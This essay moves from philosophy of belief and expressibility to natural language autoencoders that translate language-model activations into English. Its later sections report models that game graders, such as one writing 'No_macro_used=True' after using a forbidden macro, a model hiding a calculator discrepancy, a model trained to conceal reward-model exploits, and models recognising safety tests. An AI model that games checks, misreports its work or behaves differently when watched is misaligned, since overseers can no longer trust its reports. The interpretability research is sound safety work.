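Here ∀*r* means "for every real number *r*" and ∃*x* means "there is some object *x*". ⋁ₚ stands for an "or" with one clause for each sentence *p* in the language, including sentences that contain *x*, such as "*x* is a real number". Whichever number *r* is, setting *x* to *r* makes the clause for that sentence true, so a countable language is enough to state every such fact.

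A critic could try a larger collection. If there are *k* objects, where *k* is infinite, this method seems able to express only *k* properties. But there are 2ᵏ sets of those properties, a larger infinity, and for each set there is the further property of having every property in it. Hofweber answers that sets are objects too, so *x* can also stand for a set. Any object the critic adds to produce new facts is also a new value for *x*.

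The difficulty is that nobody can pick out most real numbers, by pointing or in any other way. Hofweber grants this but sets aside limits on which objects we can refer to, because a more capable creature could tell us its name for an object, just as we refer to Socrates by a name passed down from people who knew him. So his reply defends expressibility in a generous version of the truth-conditions sense, even though current vocabulary has no sentences for most of these facts.

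The argument also has little bearing on beliefs, since most of the facts it covers are ones nobody believes. Hofweber observes that our concepts, like our words, seem to allow at most countably many types of thought. A machine with finite memory has only finitely many states. So if some belief can't be put into a sentence, it is not because there are too few sentences.

A speaker can express a credence by adding a second claim, about the believer, to a sentence, such as "My credence is 0.8." Most numbers between 0 and 1 have no numeral of finite length, but six decimal places give any credence to within a millionth, and hardly any decision would depend on the remainder. Combinations are a bigger problem. If 30 bridges can each be open or shut, a full set of credences over the combinations takes 2³⁰ − 1 numbers, which is more than a billion. Unless some pattern allows a shorter summary, language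 can express the truth conditions and credences of this belief, but not at a readable length.

### "That shade"

Most people can tell apart far more shades of green than they have words for. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans thought that we don't have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can distinguish, and concluded that perception has a kind of content that doesn't depend on the perceiver's concepts. If beliefs had such content too, a sentence built from concepts might not be able to capture it.

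John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that someone looking at a sample can think of its colour as "that shade". This concept is exactly as fine-grained as the experience, because the sample itself determines which shade is meant. McDowell required that the person be able to keep the shade in mind at least briefly after the sample was gone. Sean Kelly later objected that people can often distinguish two shades side by side but fail to recognise either afterwards. If having a concept of a shade means being able to recognise it again, "that shade" does not always express a concept.

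Kelly's objection is a serious problem for McDowell's theory of perception, but it matters less for beliefs. Evans held that people do apply concepts when they make a judgement based on what they see. "The door is that shade" has the right truth conditions as long as the sample is there, whether or not the speaker would recognise the shade tomorrow.

The sentence is much less helpful in a letter, because the reader has no sample. A colour code can replace the sample. The six-character codes web designers use cover about 16.8 million colours, so a short text can specify the door's shade to within that system's precision. A printer could reproduce the shade closely from the code, but few readers could picture it, as with the faces in Drexler's example.

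We leave much of what we perceive unstated because it is irrelevant. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, compares the message "your bicycle has been stolen" (about 192 bits) with a 15-second video of the theft (about 12,000,000 bits). The video also shows what the thief looked like and how he broke the lock. More sentences could describe many of these details, but the owner may only need to know that the bicycle is gone.

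Rothschild thinks that leaving out such detail makes language especially good for reasoning. A text has far fewer possible next words than a video has possible next frames, so prediction is much easier. In his view, this explains why large language models were the only AI systems of 2024 that could reason fairly well about many subjects. He treats expressive power as a separate advantage, and limits his claim about it to the sorts of thought people can imagine having. That limit is sensible, because our failure to think of an inexpressible thought would be poor evidence about minds unlike ours.

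### Beliefs about "I" and "now"

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Then Perry realised that he was the shopper, and stopped to rearrange the sack in his trolley.

Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He changed his behaviour only when he formed a belief he would express as "I am making a mess". If "I" is replaced with a description or a name, the belief no longer explains the change. If Perry had forgotten his own name, he could have believed that John Perry was making a mess and carried on searching. Words for times work the same way. In another of his examples, a professor knows that a meeting starts at noon, but gets up to go only when he comes to believe that it starts now.

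These beliefs can be expressed in the sense that a sentence can capture their truth conditions, at least on Hofweber's way of counting propositions. "I am making a mess", when Perry says it, is true in the same circumstances as "John Perry is making a mess". Hofweber also considers the alternative view that "I am hungry now" states a proposition that only one person can express, and only at one moment. On that view there are clearly many inexpressible truths, but he regards this as trivial, because it results from the requirement to be a particular person at a particular time and not from any limit on what minds like ours can represent.

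The question is not trivial if we want to know whether a reader could use the belief. A bystander who reads "I am making a mess" in Perry's notebook and takes it to be about themselves will look down at their own trolley. If they read "Perry believes that he himself is making a mess", they can predict that he will stop, but they have no reason to stop their own trolley. No rewording can remove this difference, because how a belief affects what someone does depends on who holds it. A written note can help by replacing "I" and "now" with names and dates, but each reader must still work out whether they are the person named and whether the date has come.

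### Thinking with maps

Elisabeth Camp argued in *Thinking with Maps* (2007) that thought need not have the form of sentences. A road map represents the world and can be inaccurate. Mapmakers can recombine its symbols like words, placing the symbol for a bridge anywhere on the map. But the map represents where things are by where their symbols are, without anything like a subject and a predicate.

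Suppose a dispatcher has a mental map of 50 villages. The map has two coordinates for each village, 100 in total, and these determine the distances between all 1,225 pairs. If she learns that one village is further north than she thought, moving it on the map updates its distances to the other 49 at once. If she had memorised the distances as separate sentences, she would have needed to correct up to 49 of them.

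This argument is about the form of a belief and doesn't show that maps have contents that sentences can't state. Fifty sentences, each giving one village's coordinates, would have the same truth conditions as the map, to the map's precision, and would fit on one or two pages. A reader could calculate every distance from them using Pythagoras's theorem, though someone looking at the map can see which of two villages is nearer to the Arnfield bridge without calculating.

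Expressibility in the sense of use therefore comes in degrees. A reader with enough time and a pencil could reach all the dispatcher's conclusions from the list and redraw the map. Ordinary maps also have limits, as Camp recognised. They have no simple way to show that one of two bridges is shut without showing which, while a sentence can easily state this.

### Knowing how

Many people can ride a bicycle but can't say how they do it. Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is the case. If he was right, know-how guides much of what we do without being an attitude to any proposition, so it may have no content that a sentence could state.

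In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied that know-how is knowledge of propositions. They began with the grammar of phrases like "know where". To know where the bridge is, a person has to know, of some place, that the bridge is there. Similarly, they argued, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride a bicycle. The sentence "This is a way for Hannah to ride a bicycle", said while pointing at a cyclist, could state what she knows.

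But Hannah could watch the cyclist, accept this sentence and still fall off. Stanley and Williamson therefore added that she must think of *w* in a practical way, which they called a practical mode of presentation. Two people can then know the same proposition about a way of riding, but only the one who thinks of it practically knows how to ride. Critics suspect that this addition reintroduces the ability that the theory was supposed to explain.

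Know-how gives no example of a belief that lacks a sentence with its truth conditions, because it is either knowledge of a proposition that a sentence can state, as Stanley and Williamson argue, or not a belief, as Ryle argues. But learning such a sentence doesn't always give a person the skill. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave a rule that cyclists follow without knowing it: for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of each turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Anyone can memorise this rule, but doing so won't enable them to balance on a bicycle.

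## How well can a model's vectors be translated into sentences and back?

Writing out an activation's 20,000 digits preserves it exactly but doesn't tell a reader what it is about. A readable translation will almost certainly lose some information. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic measured this loss by translating activations into English, translating the English back into vectors, and comparing the results with the originals.

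### Earlier ways of reading activations

The logit lens is one of the simplest methods. It takes an activation from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's final step, which gives a probability for every token. When the delivery agent's model is partway through the council notice, the lens might give high probabilities to "closed" and "shut". Like the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder, these tokens are keywords, and nothing links them to the bridge.

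Other researchers insert the activation into a language model's input, in place of a word's embedding, and ask the model about it. Models can sometimes answer without special training, but training helps a lot. In LatentQA, for example, researchers might instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics and record its activations later in the conversation. A second model then learns to answer questions about the conversation from those activations alone. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2026) trained such models on a wider range of tasks, including predicting the text near an activation. The resulting oracles could report facts that had been trained into a model but did not appear in its input.

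This training requires questions with known answers, but nobody knows the answers for most of what an activation encodes. The question can also suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether the model expects the bridge to close may answer yes because the question mentions a closure. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles gave confident, made-up answers when pressed for specifics. Many apparent successes were paraphrases of nearby text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data and activations from more layers have since made the oracles more convenient but only marginally more capable.

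### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which is built from two copies of the target, the model being studied. One copy becomes a verbalizer, which converts an activation into text, and the other becomes a reconstructor, which converts that text back into an activation. An NLA needs neither questions nor known answers.

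Suppose the target is processing the council notice. Software records its activation at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network, and rescales it to a length of 1 so only its direction matters. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description and contains a placeholder token, whose embedding the software replaces with the rescaled activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in all. For the notice, these might mention a council announcement, a bridge closure and a date in spring.

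The reconstructor sees only this description. It keeps the target's layers up to the one that the activation came from, computes its own activation at the end of the text, and converts that into a guess at the original with a learned linear formula. The two models train together to reduce

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where *h* is the original activation, *z* is the description that the verbalizer wrote for it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's guess. The double bars and the square mean that we subtract the two vectors entry by entry, square the differences and add them up. If *h* were (0.6, 0.8) and the guess were (0.8, 0.6), the error would be 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

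Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, using the middle layer of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and 128-token descriptions. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed something similar in 2023.

### Training the two halves

Starting the verbalizer and the reconstructor as plain copies of the target model did not work. The verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both halves a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would have to be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. For a passage that stopped partway through the title of a Korean chronicle, the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, Claude wrote that the title needed completing and that the style was that of a formal history.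 The researchers then trained the verbalizer to write such summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

These summaries are another model's guesses, based on the text alone. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases into the descriptions, and the summaries' characteristic style persists through the rest of the training.

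In the next stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. The reconstructor learns by regression: each step adjusts its weights to bring its output slightly closer to the original activation. The verbalizer can't learn this way because its output is whole words, so it learns by reinforcement, where a description that leads to a smaller error gets a larger reward. If four descriptions of one activation lead to errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, training makes the last more likely and the first less likely.

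Nothing in the loss requires the descriptions to be in English. In some early runs without the warm start, the text turned to gibberish while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers also penalise the verbalizer for moving away from the word probabilities it had after the warm start. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the warm start and this penalty, and not the reconstruction goal, are what keep the descriptions in fluent English. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

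D = Σ p log(p / q)

Here *q* is the probability that the warm-started verbalizer gave a word, *p* is the probability that the current one gives it, and the sum runs over all possible next words. Suppose the warm-started verbalizer gave "closure" a probability of 0.6. Raising this to 0.8, and reducing the other words' probabilities in proportion, gives a penalty of only 0.09. Raising a meaningless token from 0.001 to 0.99 gives a penalty of about 6.8. The verbalizer can still do this if the reward is large enough, so the penalty discourages a private code without ruling one out. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, or translating them into French, lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information was evidently in their meaning rather than their exact wording.

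The verbalizer could also earn a high reward by copying the text that the target read. The reconstructor is a near-copy of the target, so it would compute almost the same activation from the same words. The 500-token limit prevents complete copying, because the target read more than that, but descriptions do sometimes quote whole sentences.

### What the scores mean

A raw error is hard to interpret, so the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, written h̄:

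FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how much the NLA reduces the error compared with always guessing the average. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.60 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.60 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the NLA does no better than guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it makes no error.

The warm start typically brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and by the end of training it was between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models tested. The developer kitft reports in *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* that a released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.752 on text like its training data. Progress slows during training, since each doubling of training steps adds roughly the same amount to the FVE. Going from 0.38 to 0.71 on Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

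Chalnev reports a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between original and reconstructed activations, which isn't directly comparable to a fraction of variance explained (FVE). The FVE also depends on how much error would come from guessing the average activation every time. For two vectors of length 1, the squared error is 2 × (1 − cosine), or 0.4 here. If activations pointed evenly in all directions, guessing the average would give an error of 1, and the FVE would be 0.6. But activations usually have a lot in common, which makes the average a better guess. If guessing it gave an error of only 0.5, the same cosine would mean an FVE of 0.2.

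Chalnev's descriptions were still specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. This is a modest result, because specifying one item in 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, and Chalnev treats it as a check that the round trip works.

Much of a high FVE may also come from text the target has just read. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. One of their NLAs, which often quoted the text, reached about 0.8. Anyone with the transcript could have supplied those 12 tokens, so an NLA's FVE doesn't measure the share of the model's hidden thinking that the NLA has put into words.

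### What the missing part could be

An FVE of 0.75 means that the reconstruction misses a quarter of the variance. Some of that quarter may be noise, meaning variation that has no effect on later layers. If so, a description doesn't need to include it, and there would be no point in aiming for an FVE of 1.

Some of it may be detail too fine to fit into the text. At best, each bit of information about a normally distributed number cuts the expected squared error to a quarter of what it was. If an activation had 4,096 such numbers, all independent, an FVE of 0.75 would take 4,096 bits and an FVE of 0.94 would take 8,192. 500 tokens can hold at most 8,300 bits, and readable English holds far less. Saglam and colleagues found that most of an activation's variation lies in relatively few dimensions, which is probably why NLAs do as well as they do.

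Translating a vector into sentences could lose a credence, such as 0.8 that the bridge is closed. Counting how many descriptions mention the closure wouldn't recover it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn, about a different belief, that if 20% of descriptions mention it, the model's credence in it need not be 20%.

The text may also have left out content that it could have stated. Chalnev tested this by comparing linear probes on the activations with a language model that answered the same questions from the descriptions. Guessing would score about 50%.

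| Question about the text | Probe on the activation | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is it about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is it singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| What is the person's gender? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The descriptions contained almost no information about the language, although the activation plainly did. Chalnev suspected that this was because the verbalizer had been trained only on English text, and adding other languages to its training raised the score to 78.5%. Similarly, for sums with two-digit answers, a probe always recovered the answer's first digit, but the descriptions contained it only 52% of the time. They tended to contain numbers such as 10, 12 and 15 whatever the sum was.

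English has words for languages and digits, so these failures come from the translator, not from a limit of language. Other content may be impossible to put into words, or at least into any words the model can find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for some unusual behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it. A person who found the trigger might be able to state it in a sentence. Noise and poor training can also lower the FVE, so a low score isn't enough to identify such cases.

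The size of an error also doesn't show how much it matters. Suppose the direction for "the bridge is shut" accounts for 0.1% of the variance. If a reconstruction reversed this direction but was otherwise perfect, its error would be twice the size of that component. Squaring makes that four times the component's variance, or 0.4% of the total. The FVE would still be 0.996, but a model using the reconstruction to route a lorry would send it to a closed bridge.

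### Changing behaviour by editing a description

Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use asks whether a state affects what the system does. NLAs allow a convenient test of this, because a researcher can change a belief by editing English. The reconstructor converts both the original and the edited description into vectors, and the difference between them gives a direction for the edit:

Δ = R(edited) − R(original)

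The researcher adds this direction at a chosen strength to the target's activation and lets the target continue. Subtracting removes most of the error common to both reconstructions.

In the best-known example, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and ended the second with "rabbit". The descriptions already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the descriptions, and added the resulting direction at that one token. When they added it strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. The edit worked roughly half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

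Replacing the entire activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but in Claude Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse". The choice of layer may partly explain the difference, because earlier work had already identified the layer responsible for planning the rhyme in Haiku 3.5.

In the rhyme experiment, the edited text contains "mouse", so the new direction might just make the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and did not mention the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. With this edit, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did without it, and more often than when they added a random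 vector. The edit contained no numbers, so the change is harder to explain as a push towards a particular answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice, but note that it could equally represent the instructions or be a disposition towards a certain output. The edit might work much like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. This objection seems right in that passing the test of use doesn't show that the state meets the other standards for a belief. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

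### Adding and subtracting meanings

These edits rely on the assumption that the difference between two vectors corresponds to the difference between two meanings. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in the other direction, from vectors to sentences. They recorded an activation for each of 905 words, then combined them as in the old word-embedding puzzle that subtracts "man" from "king" and adds "woman". The verbalizer had been trained only on single activations, not combinations. If translation is compositional, meaning that combining vectors combines the meanings of their translations, its description of the result should mention "queen".

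The researchers tried about 30,000 such combinations on released NLAs for four open models. At the best token position, the descriptions mentioned the target word, the equivalent of "queen", 80% to 87% of the time. They mentioned the two added words less often and almost never mentioned the subtracted one, so the verbalizer was responding to the subtraction. To test whether the equivalent of "woman" was enough to suggest the target, the researchers kept only the puzzles in which that word never produced the target by itself. The combination still produced the target 77% to 82% of the time.

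In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) found another sign that verbalizers can handle unfamiliar vectors. When they gave one the dictionary directions of a sparse autoencoder, it sometimes wrote passable labels. They stress that the trial was informal.

The analogies are good evidence that translation preserves simple relations between words, but they don't show that it preserves the structure of a proposition. A verbalizer could solve every analogy and still swap the plaintiff and defendant when describing a lawsuit.

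The same study found that an NLA can often be reused after its target is fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower task. This would help users such as the haulage firm, which might train its model on council notices and could not afford a new NLA. After light fine-tuning, reconstruction did not get worse for Qwen2.5-7B's NLA and got only slightly worse, at most, for the two Gemma NLAs. The NLA for Llama-3.3-70B lost between 0.24 and 0.39 of its FVE on prompts about the new task. Training a version of Qwen on a vast amount of extra code changed it so much that the old NLA was useless.

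### Questions nobody thought to ask

Researchers have to give a probe or an oracle a question, and they may not know what to ask when a model does something strange. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case where the model answered in Russian, the user had mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of the model's vectors referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and that the model still answered in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

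The model seemed to have inferred that the user's first language was not English. The descriptions led the researchers to guess that some of its training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, which would reward the model for inferring where a user came from. They searched the training data and found such examples.

In another case, the researchers rigged the model's calculator to return 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the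 model had noticed the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

In the audit, a harder test, an auditing agent, itself a Claude model, had to discover that another model's odd behaviours all came from a known set of biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Researchers had trained the audited model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such biases. The supposed biases ranged from giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate to giving lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

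Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that auditors that could not search the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA. Without one, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and read NLA descriptions that referred to known biases of reward models, some of which mentioned the Oxford study.

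An NLA can reveal a motive that the model conceals, although the auditor failed in at least 85% of its attempts. The NLA did not help the auditor find significantly more of the odd behaviours, only the connection between them. When the auditor could search only the documents from the first stage of training, it usually found the invented study without the NLA, which gave no benefit.

It is less clear where the NLA got its information about the study. Its training text included none of the documents, but both its halves began as copies of the misaligned model, so information about the study was already in their weights. The verbalizer may have decoded the connection from an activation, or an activation about chocolate may have prompted it to produce the connection from its weights. An auditor can use the clue in either case, but it would be a translation of the activation only in the first.

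The outcome also depended on which layer the NLA read. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, while NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

### More layers, more positions and longer training

Bazzani and Mossing tried to remove this dependence on a single layer. Their standard NLA read layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They built another that read 28 layers at once, though its reconstructor still had to restore only layer 24. It was better at detecting concepts they had inserted at layer 12, as one would expect, and it roughly matched or beat the standard NLA on their other tests. Having the reconstructor restore several layers brought no clear benefit.

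They also added a summary of the activations at all earlier tokens, with learned weights for how much each one counted. This helped the descriptions show when a book was written, which is seldom clear from one word, but made little difference elsewhere. Supplying the activations from 12 consecutive tokens separately had a similar benefit but encouraged copying. The descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA.

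Long transcripts are a separate problem because an NLA writes up to 500 tokens about every activation, so covering 10,000 tokens of the delivery agent's work could take 5 million tokens of description. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the amount of description by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Averaging over 16 tokens shrinks a signal present at only one of them to a sixteenth of its strength. Unrelated content that varies at random from token to token shrinks only to about a quarter, so the signal becomes harder to detect. A signal present at all 16 tokens keeps its full strength and stands out more. In their tests, averaging made it harder to recover a secret word that showed up mainly at one token. It made it easier to spot that the model was inventing a fact, as long as the stretch was no longer than the invented passage.

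Descriptions often improve as reconstruction does, but not always. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, scores on tests of what the descriptions revealed rose with FVE, though sometimes only slightly. For example, Opus 4.6's NLA went from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs of 500 steps. Every ability they tested improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, some, such as detecting inserted concepts, kept improving, while others levelled off. Two got worse even though reconstruction was still improving. These were showing when a book had been written and naming a plausible method by which the model had solved a maths problem.

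Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the two abilities declined because the verbalizer has limited space and training rewards it only for restoring the vector. An auditor may learn how the model reached its answer from a phrase such as "by Vieta's formula", but the phrase may do little to help restore the vector. With more training, the verbalizer replaces it with something that helps more, perhaps a detail of the problem's wording that the auditor could have read in the transcript.

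## Does a translation that restores the vector say what the model believes?

Training rewards an NLA's description for restoring the vector, but a description can restore the vector and still be wrong about the model. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description only has to identify a vector to restore it. To be faithful, a description must also be true of the activation and of what the activation does in the model.

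Suppose a tag in the haulage firm's key cabinet reads "red lorry, good brakes". The firm owns only one red lorry, so anyone who follows the tag takes the right keys, even if the lorry's brakes failed last week. Fetching the keys therefore tests the word "red" but not the claim about the brakes, which someone would have to drive the lorry to check.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

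Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that makes two claims, that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the vector. If so, the reconstruction would be no worse if the second claim were deleted or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the second claim does affect the reconstruction, it improves the description's score by bringing the reconstructed vector closer to the original, whether or not the claim is true.

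Researchers can instead test an interpretation by intervening on the model. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about what the feature did, the answer would probably not have changed this way.

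A good reconstruction doesn't prove that a description is true, but truth and reconstruction quality could still be correlated in practice if true claims usually bring the reconstruction closer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor converted the NLA's description and descriptions from eight other conversations into vectors. The vector from the right description was closer to the original activation in all 320 comparisons.

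Another model then changed one claim in each description, for instance by replacing "trademark" with "copyright", and kept almost all the other words. Across 35 conversations, the original description beat the altered one 60.2% of the time. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this result is compatible with the 50% expected from guessing.

A human reader would probably do no better, because the reconstructor had trained alongside the verbalizer and the test compared its output with the real activation. But Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true. If the altered claim was already false in the original, neither version was true, which could have pulled the result towards 50%. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) avoids this assumption by using stories and marketplaces built from fixed templates, so researchers know the true content of every activation.

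### Which claims are more likely to be true

A confabulation is a specific, fluent claim that is false. To study confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text Opus had read. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA produced a description with the right subject but a false claim that the passage referred to the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, a chronicle. Most of the false claims had at least some connection to the text.

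Claims that recurred at several tokens were also more likely to be true. If descriptions of the council notice mention a road closure at eight of ten tokens and "12 March" at only one, the closure is more likely to be true than the date. Repetition is only a rough guide, though, because a verbalizer with a fixed bias would repeat its mistakes across tokens.

The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

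Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the reconstructor partly distinguishes true claims from false ones. Šekrst and Geld think it responds instead to how close a claim is to the right region of the vector space. A false claim about a Korean chronicle is still roughly in that region, while one about cookery isn't, and true claims are on average the closest. They also note that the rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat during training, although it should have fallen if reconstruction strongly favoured true claims. The deletion results fit both accounts, but the flat confabulation rate supports Šekrst and Geld's.

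These tests covered only claims about the input text, which are easier to check than claims about what the model is doing. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". Both facts are visible in the transcript. The NLA's descriptions also called the line a trick to mislead the grader, but the transcript isn't enough to confirm or rule that out.

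### Hidden codes and copied text

A description could also restore the vector through a code that readers don't notice, such as the order of its passages or an odd choice of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that shuffling the passages lowered the FVE only slightly, as the paraphrases and French translations had, and that none of these losses grew during training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE more, but these edits also remove information. In Denamganaï's test, rewording a description did only 2.1% as much damage as replacing it with one from another conversation.

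This is good evidence against codes that depend on wording or order. But a code that depends on meaning could pass all these tests. If a verbalizer always wrote "tunnel" for bridges and "bridge" for tunnels, the reconstructor could learn to swap them back, and a French translation would preserve the error.

An independent robustness study found that a description can restore the vector even when little of it is true. The researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the summaries used in the warm start. The finished NLA had an FVE of 0.70 with ordinary summaries and 0.68 with summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. Another Claude model then checked the claims in both NLAs' descriptions against the text and found that only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims and 0.7% of the second's were accurate. For the first NLA, the share of accurate claims had been 21%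 after the warm start, so further training made its descriptions less accurate even as its reconstructions improved.

Training did remove text that served no purpose. In another run, the researchers ended every warm-start summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", and the verbalizer dropped the sentence within 100 training steps.

They suggest two ways mostly false descriptions could restore a vector. A few true fragments may account for most of the restoration, especially the last words of the text, which even the false summaries usually quoted. An NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the final token reached an FVE of 0.67, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode, as with the swapped bridges and tunnels.

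The study used a small, dated model and only 20,000 documents. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, with 64% of its claims about themes correct, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Yet its FVE was lower, at 0.61, so FVE is a poor way to compare the accuracy of different NLAs.

Copying the text is a simpler way to identify an activation. In Bazzani and Mossing's test, the last 12 tokens of the text gave an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA that read activations at 12 positions. The NLA therefore removed less than half of the error that copying left.

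A description of the delivery agent's activation might accurately quote "the bridge will close in March" from the notice without showing whether the agent believes the notice. Bazzani and Mossing don't currently consider quoting a major problem, because the NLA that quoted the most scored about as well as the others on most of their tests.

### The belief "I am being tested"

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them, because it may behave better during a test than in ordinary use. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and it never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But the NLA's descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

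Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this unverbalized evaluation awareness. To measure it, they took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A grader flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Even if only one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, the grader would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts, assuming the mistakes were independent.

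Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers made three changes that should raise or lower its credence and checked whether the measure moved in the same direction.

They first compared tests with ordinary use. The grader flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text. The comparison is imprecise because 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A result just above 5% is therefore weak evidence on its own, though the overall pattern is more convincing.

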